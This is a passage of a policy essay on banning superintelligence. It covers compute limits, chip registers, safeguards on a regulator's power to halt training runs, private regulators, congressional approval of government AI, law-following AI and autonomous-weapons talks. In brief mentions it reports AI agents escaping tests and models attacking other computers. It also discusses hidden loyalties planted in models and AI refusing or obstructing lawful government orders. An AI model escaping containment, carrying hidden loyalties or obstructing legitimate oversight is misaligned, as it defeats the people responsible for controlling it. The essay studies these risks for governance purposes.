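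A company that built superintelligence would also have to surrender it to the federal government for destruction. The government would therefore temporarily have a system that the law forbids everyone to have. Governments do not always destroy dangerous materials as planned. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus in 1999, but the United States and Russia kept theirs for research. It would be safer to erase the model on the company's own computers, in front of witnesses from outside the executive branch.

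The bill's sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Unless the bill expressly covers federal agencies, the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Such an exemption would reserve superintelligence for the government instead of denying it to everyone, and all of Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a single government project would then apply.

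Most of the new power in the bill comes from the charter, the approvals and the right of access. A narrower law could ban superintelligence without them, but it would still need a way to catch violators.

### Checking compliance

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to limit computation, which officials can measure far more easily than intelligence. Developers would report any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations in total or ran at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nobody could exceed 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ a second. The bill's pause begins at a level where this plan would only require a report.

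Officials would start by counting chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, so a few companies' sales records would cover most of the supply. Sellers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report whenever they moved, resold or scrapped one. The register might show that a company has 10,000 chips in Ohio, but it would contain nothing about the people using a chatbot that runs on them. It would omit smuggled chips, as well as chips sold before the register began, unless their owners reported them.

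Inspectors would then compare the register with what is in the buildings. They can find large data centres by their electricity use. Inside, they would check the chips' serial numbers and how the chips are connected, since training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. Keep the Future Human suggests building chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would cap the size of each group. Inspectors would learn little about users by counting machines, but if they could also read the stored data, they could see hospital records, company emails and private conversations with chatbots. The "full access" promised in the bill would be far more intrusive if it covered customers' data.

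Finally, officials would check the developer's report of how much computation each training run used. The H100, a common Nvidia chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If a company with that many chips reported a run of only 5 × 10²⁴, it would have to explain what the chips did the rest of the time. It may truthfully answer that they were serving customers, but proving this could mean handing over records of what the customers did, so this check comes closer than the other two to monitoring ordinary users.

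Officials could avoid those records by collecting only totals. Keep the Future Human proposes automatic readings from the hardware that give no access to data or models, and software that outsiders can inspect to confirm it records nothing else. Reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, the chips would produce a cryptographic proof of how much computation went into a model.

The same hardware could also enforce the limits. Chips could be designed to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. That would make a ban much easier to enforce, but it would also let whoever issues the permissions shut down a newspaper's or an opposition party's AI systems. Officials don't need this power to measure computation.

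None of these checks shows whether a model is superintelligent. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, and if officials do the testing, they get to use it for a while. A limit on computation is cruder, because it forbids large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. It is still preferable for anyone who mainly fears the state, because it gives officials no access to the model and little discretion. It also requires less expertise, since officials can count chips without understanding AI very well. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that officials may "fail to understand the challenge entirely" (*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, 2025).

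### If the computation needed falls tenfold

A limit on computation works only while dangerous systems need more than the limit allows. If a better training method cuts the computation they need by 90 per cent, regulators have to lower the limit by 90 per cent to keep the same protection. The table shows what each level of computation requires, assuming H100 chips at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

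| Operations in the training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost | Power | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | 450 megawatts | The largest companies and some states |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $14 million | 4.5 megawatts | Many AI developers and large firms |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | $1.4 million | 450 kilowatts | Universities and well-funded start-ups |
| 10²³ | 32 | $140,000 | 45 kilowatts | Small firms and some individuals |

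A monitoring threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden industry and hardly anyone else. The government already plans to monitor smaller groups of chips abroad, since the Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centres applies from about 750 H100s. But a developer could stay under a chip limit by training for longer. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 13 months on 750 H100s.

After a tenfold fall, the regulator would have to look for groups of 320 chips, which many universities and companies have for ordinary reasons. After a second tenfold fall, it would have to look for groups of 32, which fit in four servers in a back room. Electricity bills would no longer reveal such sites, because each would draw 45 kilowatts, roughly what 40 American homes use. The regulator would have to rely on cloud companies to identify small customers, on informers, or on controls built into every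 chip.

Past progress suggests that this could happen quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (range 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the computation needed falls tenfold in a little over two years, or in about one and a half to four years across the range. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether it applies to superintelligence. A ban might also slow the trend, since researchers could no longer test new methods on the largest models.

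A low limit would postpone the problem. Suppose that superintelligence now requires 10²⁸ operations, an invented figure. A cap of 10²⁷ would leave a tenfold margin. Progress at the estimated rate would use that up in about 27 months. A cap of 10²⁵ would last almost seven years, but it would stop a far larger number of harmless models. When the margin runs out, governments have to watch smaller users, restrict chips and research as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, or accept that some people will evade the ban. Keep the Future Human presents its scheme as a way to gain time. It concedes that its limits would catch ever smaller clusters as hardware improves, perhaps down to single chips, and that computation may eventually stop being a useful measure.

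The facts currently support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. A ban that relied on chip registers and computation totals would give the state less power over citizens than a licensing department would, and it could begin with a few large companies. Each time the amount of computation needed to build superintelligence falls, their claim becomes weaker and Bostrom's stronger.

Models already public make the ban harder to keep narrow. Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and published it in 2024, so anyone can download a model that exceeds the bill's reported threshold. Improving it may take only a small fraction of the original computation, and a chip register would not show who has a copy.

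## Limits on the power of the state that regulates AI

Counting chips gives officials little power over citizens, but someone must still be able to stop a company that breaks the limit. An official with that power may use it against a company he merely dislikes. Several designs are meant to restrain both providers and the government. Some limit the regulator's power or divide it among several bodies, and others limit the AI that the government may use.

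### A 30-day halt

Suppose a law lets an agency halt any training run for 30 days if the agency finds a "serious risk to public safety". A provider is training its next model on 100,000 chips, and its chief executive has criticised the president and refused a term in a military contract.

Tests of frontier models often turn up something worrying, so the agency already has an ambiguous result on file for this provider, as it does for its rivals, and does not need to forge evidence. An aide to the president telephones the head of the agency, who signs the order that afternoon. The engineers save the half-trained model and stop training. At $2 per chip-hour, a month of idle chips costs $144 million, although the company can recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. The lost month may cost it more, because a rival that accepted the military's terms releases a new model in the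 meantime.

On day 25, an official mentions that the agency will not need a second order if the company becomes more cooperative. The company signs the contract, the order lapses, and no court hears the case. Other providers will have noticed, so the agency may not have to do this again.

### Tests, reasons and judges

The phrase "serious risk to public safety" could cover almost any result in the agency's files. A narrower law might allow a halt only if a model in training has entered an outside computer without permission or has scored above a published level on a named test. The agency would then have to cite a specific event or score, but the law might not cover a new kind of danger. One compromise is to allow a halt of a few days on a vague finding and require a specific finding for the full 30 days.

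A narrow legal test doesn't prevent selective enforcement. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026, so an agency with this power could have halted whichever company it disliked and justified it with a true finding. To make this harder, the law could require the agency to explain in writing which other training runs meet the legal test and why it left them alone.

Written reasons also make it easier to show that an official reason is false. American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with new ones later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, seemed contrived. The department's records showed that the secretary had wanted the question before he had that reason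 for it.

This safeguard weakens if the agency relies on AI to make its decisions. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that it is harder to make the executive justify a choice when it is hard to see how its systems reached that choice. If an AI evaluator rates a training run as 83 per cent likely to be dangerous, the number gives a judge no reasoning to examine. The law could require the agency to give the company the test so that its engineers can repeat it.

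A 30-day order to halt could almost expire before a judge intervened. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them, and she took six months to strike down the designation. Courts also tend to dismiss a case once the order has expired, although they make an exception for short-lived wrongs that are likely to happen again.

American food law has a faster procedure. The Food and Drug Administration can detain suspect food for up to 20 days, or 30 if necessary. If the owner appeals, the detention ends automatically unless the agency offers an informal hearing and confirms the detention within five days. A similar rule for AI would prevent an agency from prolonging a halt by ignoring the company's objections. But the agency would hold the hearing itself, so the company would also need a quick route to a judge. Even then, judges often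 defer to the government on national security.

### Expiry dates and reports outside the executive

A 30-day limit on an order does little to restrain an agency that can renew it on the same evidence. Even if the agency must make new findings each time, as the FRONTIER Act requires, a halt could last indefinitely. Congress can also put an expiry date on the power itself, so that it lapses unless lawmakers vote to keep it.

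Reports to Congress and the courts are meant to tell them how the executive is using its power. But proposals for reporting often send information only to the executive. Stix and colleagues, for example, would have companies share safety information about their internal AI systems with "relevant government agencies". If only the executive receives it, nobody outside the executive can check how officials use the information.

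The surveillance power in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, shows what expiry dates and reports can achieve. It let the FBI demand business records and was set to expire at the end of 2005, but lawmakers extended it several times. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court approved the programme and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it, but neither stopped it. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified documents. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. With the power due to expire again that June, Congress ended the bulk collection.

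The expiry date helped, but only after a leak made the programme a public issue. So reports on AI halts would work better if the agency had to publish at least a summary within days. The full report could go to committee members from both parties and to a judge who also hears from the company, since the surveillance court normally heard only the government's side.

### A regulator that does not use AI

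An agency that both buys and regulates AI might halt a training run to get better contract terms. Congress could instead give the power to halt training runs to a body with no AI contracts. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could send that body evidence but could not order a halt themselves. The body would lack some expertise, because the people who know most about foreign weapons programmes work for agencies that want to use AI.

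The separation is also weaker if both bodies answer to the same president. When the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and it was not very reassuring that these were different departments. Congress could create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but since 2025 the Supreme Court has let President Trump dismiss members of several such commissions while they sued to keep their jobs.

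### Private regulators licensed by the state

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes moving most of the checking of AI companies from officials to private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. Under the proposal, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which writes detailed rules, monitors its clients and can fine them. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

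Hadfield and Clark use self-driving cars as an example. The government might set a maximum accident rate, and a private regulator might then use machine learning to find risky behaviour in the cars' data. Companies can switch regulators and choose between them on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark do not expect companies to choose the most lenient one, because every regulator has to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

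The proposal is partly a response to governments' reliance on industry standards. Under the international standard for managing AI, a company sets objectives such as fairness and decides the technical detail itself. The companies' own engineers write many of these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read fourteen of them and had to agree not to share them. They think elected governments should make the political choices and specialists should work out how to implement them.

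Private regulators would reduce the danger of state control because officials would not need to enter a company or handle its models. In the 30-day example, the law could require the provider's private regulator to agree before the agency halts a run. But officials could pressure that regulator through its licence, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), regulators obtain a licence in each jurisdiction where they operate. A regulator licensed by several governments would be somewhat harder for any one of them to intimidate.

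The government would still choose the targets, and it could choose political ones. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it is supposed to answer. The standard's definition of unsafe content includes violations of "core socialist values". An American department could set a target for "misinformation" in the same way, and competition among private regulators would only make the censorship cheaper. Congress would have to limit the subjects that targets may cover.

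Private regulators may also be too lenient with their clients. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. They too need official recognition, compete for business and take fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that the established agencies' ratings became less accurate as a third competitor grew.

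Hadfield and Clark answer that the government will notice poor results. This works for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose one private regulator's clients run a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster and another's run 0.1 per cent. The first regulator has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, and the second has a 99 per cent chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records and would have to judge them by tests, so officials would again face the problem of knowing less than the companies.

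The market might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that it needs enough clients to support several regulators. If five frontier providers were split among three regulators, each regulator would have fewer than two clients on average, and one with two clients could lose half its income by upsetting either of them.

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to study how the government should pay private regulators. It warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies then adapt to how closely regulators are checking, and regulators have little reason to invest in better tests. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold payment if the government finds that they missed something. The paper assumes one government strong enough to make every company hire a regulator, and does not examine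 what happens if that government abuses its position.

Another variant, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would make the system optional. Companies that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. An optional system would give officials less power, but the protection from lawsuits would give companies less reason to prevent misuse.

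### What the safeguards cost in delay

Some safeguards delay a justified halt as well as an abusive one. The delays in the table are rough guesses for the 30-day example.

| Safeguard | How it helps the disfavoured company | Delay to a justified halt | How a hostile official could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal test | The agency needs a specific event or test result | None if it already has one, otherwise about two days | Enforce the rule against only one offender |
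| Written reasons | A judge can look for a false motive | A few hours | Give bland reasons |
| A judge's approval in advance | Somebody outside the executive must agree | One or two days | Rely on judges' deference on security |
| A hearing within five days of the order | A wrongful halt can end early | None | Threaten a halt without ordering one |
| No renewal on the same evidence | The halt cannot last more than a month | None | Find similar evidence |
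| Separate regulator | The agency has no contract to win | About a day to pass on intelligence | Have the president apply pressure |
| Private regulator's agreement | A second expert examines the evidence | Two or three days | Threaten its licence |
| Report to Congress | Political opponents can ask questions | None, if sent afterwards | Classify the details |

If the agency had to run new tests, write down its reasons, convince the private regulator and then go to a judge, a justified halt could take a week to begin. That delay might be acceptable if the worry is what the finished model will be able to do, but not if the model is already attacking other computers.

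The slow safeguards can instead come after the halt. The law could let the agency stop a run for 72 hours on its own authority and require a judge's approval for the remaining 27 days. A justified halt would then start immediately, and a wrongful one would cost at most $14.4 million in idle chips, a tenth of the original figure, if the judge rejected it. The law would also have to forbid a second 72-hour order on the same evidence.

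Adding more checks has another drawback, because each one can also block justified halts. If the judge and the private regulator each independently block 70 per cent of abusive halts and 10 per cent of justified ones, together they block 91 per cent of the abusive halts but also 19 per cent of the justified ones. Whether the second check is worth having depends on how common abuse is and how much damage a dangerous run would do.

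These safeguards do little about threats that never become orders. The law could require officials to record every conversation with a provider about a possible halt, but an official making an improper threat would be unlikely to record it. Defining the power to order a halt before it is needed would still help, because officials would have less excuse for improvising with laws written for something else. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next serious incident.

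### Congressional approval for the government's own AI

Limits on the government's power to halt AI do not restrain its own use of AI. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that government dependence on private AI shifts policymaking from Congress to procurement contracts, with no public input.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI proposes giving Congress more say over major government deployments of AI. He wants Congress to ban AI by default from certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A president who wanted an exception would have to describe the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results. Congress could amend the proposal, add an expiry date, and then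 approve it by passing a law.

He loosely models this on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He argues that if one AI system can do most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department. Unlike a confirmation, each approval would have to pass both houses and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

He gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, public camera footage, intelligence and documents such as mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whom to recommend for prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. But a president could direct it at his opponents and spare his allies, and defendants find it hard to prove that the government has singled them out.

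The default ban makes congressional gridlock a protection, because the listed uses stay illegal until Congress approves them. The ban could also have changed the Pentagon dispute. If Congress had listed domestic intelligence, using Claude for it without congressional approval would have been illegal, so "all lawful uses" would not have included it.

Passing the law would be the hard part. President Trump would have little reason to sign it, and Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. O'Keefe himself thinks the strongest objection is that a polarised Congress may judge technical questions badly and prevent useful deployments. To help Congress with these questions, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff, so that each party has advisers it trusts.

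The exemptions are also a problem. O'Keefe suggests approving "narrow AI" in advance because it is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising. But facial recognition, which the Chinese authorities have used against unrest, is narrow AI. He would also exempt testing, which an agency could abuse by running a pilot project indefinitely.

Officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, much like those in the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not provided. Nobody appears to have been convicted under that act, probably in part because the Justice Department would have to prosecute officials of its own government. Suppliers might take the threat more seriously, since a later administration could prosecute them.

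### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Congress cannot watch every order that officials give to an approved system. O'Keefe and three co-authors therefore proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the system itself should refuse unlawful orders. The proceedings of an August 2025 LawAI workshop define law-following AI as agents designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means. In a lawful investigation of tax fraud, for example, such an agent would still not hack a suspect's bank account.

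This is the most direct reply to the argument from lost cooperation. But in his 2026 article, O'Keefe concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. This is partly why he wants Congress to judge each system as a whole.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding was not torture. An AI system that treated the department's advice as the law would have accepted an order to use waterboarding. A system that relied on its own interpretation might obstruct an elected government whenever the law was unclear. Refusing clear violations and referring doubtful cases to a court may be safer, but it would delay some urgent and lawful work.

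Law-following AI may also enforce the law too thoroughly, a danger the workshop discussed as "perfect enforcement". Many laws are tolerable only because police officers overlook minor offences. A government could use AI agents to punish every one, and training the agents to refuse unlawful orders would not prevent this, because the orders would be lawful.

Liability for harm done by a government's AI agents is also unsettled. Courts can punish a police officer who breaks the law, but not a program. Pope Leo XIV warned in October that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). Congress could avoid this by holding the official who deploys an agent legally responsible for what it does.

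In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that would make it harder to retrain a system to remove its refusals. Providers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' published specifications and their government contracts, and independent teams should test whether the models follow them. Auditors should search the models, the training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model.

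They also want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature, buy military AI from several providers, and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. With several providers, one corrupted model would not control the whole force, but this protection weakens if the government excludes the suppliers most likely to refuse its orders. A limit on one person's control is harder to impose in the United States, where the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Requiring several officers to confirm an order might survive a legal challenge more easily than removing part of the force from the president's command.

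Davidson and colleagues advise sharing powerful AI with several independent groups. This conflicts somewhat with safety, because more users make misuse and theft more likely. Giving Congress and the courts secure access to the same models as the executive would reduce this risk and let them check officials' claims about what a model can do.

### The Geneva weapons talks

A binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons could limit several governments' armies at once, and it would preserve a role for soldiers, who can refuse to fire. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss these weapons. Pope Leo XIV had urged them to take "concrete steps toward banning" them.

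The U.N. talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on preventing or limiting killing by machines without human control. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

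The convention's procedure made this outcome likely, because all 128 parties must agree and a government that expects to gain from autonomous weapons can therefore block limits on them. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind anyone.

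Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Five European countries that border Russia withdrew from it between December 2025 and February 2026, which shows how hard it is to keep limits on useful weapons when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted them.

Even a strong agreement might do little to protect citizens from their own government. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but that amendment excludes riots and similar disturbances. Unless the drafters widen its scope, a new protocol would probably not stop a government from sending armed drones against protesters. The ban on chemical weapons has a similar gap, since it prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds.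 Closing the gap for drones would require a domestic law such as O'Keefe's.

### What subsidiarity decides

Leo XIV's main principle for limiting the state is subsidiarity. He writes in paragraph 68 of the encyclical that higher authorities should not replace individuals, families, local communities and intermediary organisations, but should protect their freedom and coordinate their contributions. In paragraph 69 he allows the state to intervene when necessary, provided it does not permanently take over their responsibilities.

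In paragraph 71 Leo adds that in the digital world the highest level "is not the State" but the large economic and technological companies, because they set the conditions under which everybody else works and communicates. He uses subsidiarity, which people often use as an argument against government, mainly to protect people from companies, and asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. In paragraph 72 he says states and international institutions should make rules that give schools, universities, local communities and religious institutions a voice.

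A provider cannot use Leo's version of subsidiarity to claim that the state should leave it alone. Under that principle, a school, rather than a provider or a ministry, should decide whether its pupils use an AI tutor. A 30-day halt is also easier to justify than one the agency can renew forever, and permanent state control of the AI that schools and hospitals rely on would be very hard to justify.

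Subsidiarity is less helpful when a decision needs a higher authority. No town can test whether a model can break into banks, so that job belongs to a national or international body. But the paragraphs do not address whether Congress should override state AI laws. Subsidiarity favours letting California keep a stricter law, but one model serves the whole country, which is a reason for a federal rule.

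European Union law shows that the principle settles few disputes without a procedure for applying it. The EU may act only where its member states cannot achieve the goal well enough themselves. If enough national parliaments object to a proposal on these grounds, the European Commission has to reconsider it. Enough parliaments objected three times between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only one of the three proposals.

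Leo ranks companies above the state, but a company may have more influence than the state over daily life and still have to obey it, as Anthropic did in June. Subsidiarity therefore has to protect people from both companies and the state. Silverman reports that in his October address, Leo asked for decisions about the development and use of AI to be open to examination and challenge, with remedies for harm. An agency's order to halt a training run is such a decision, so this standard would give a disfavoured company the right to contest it.
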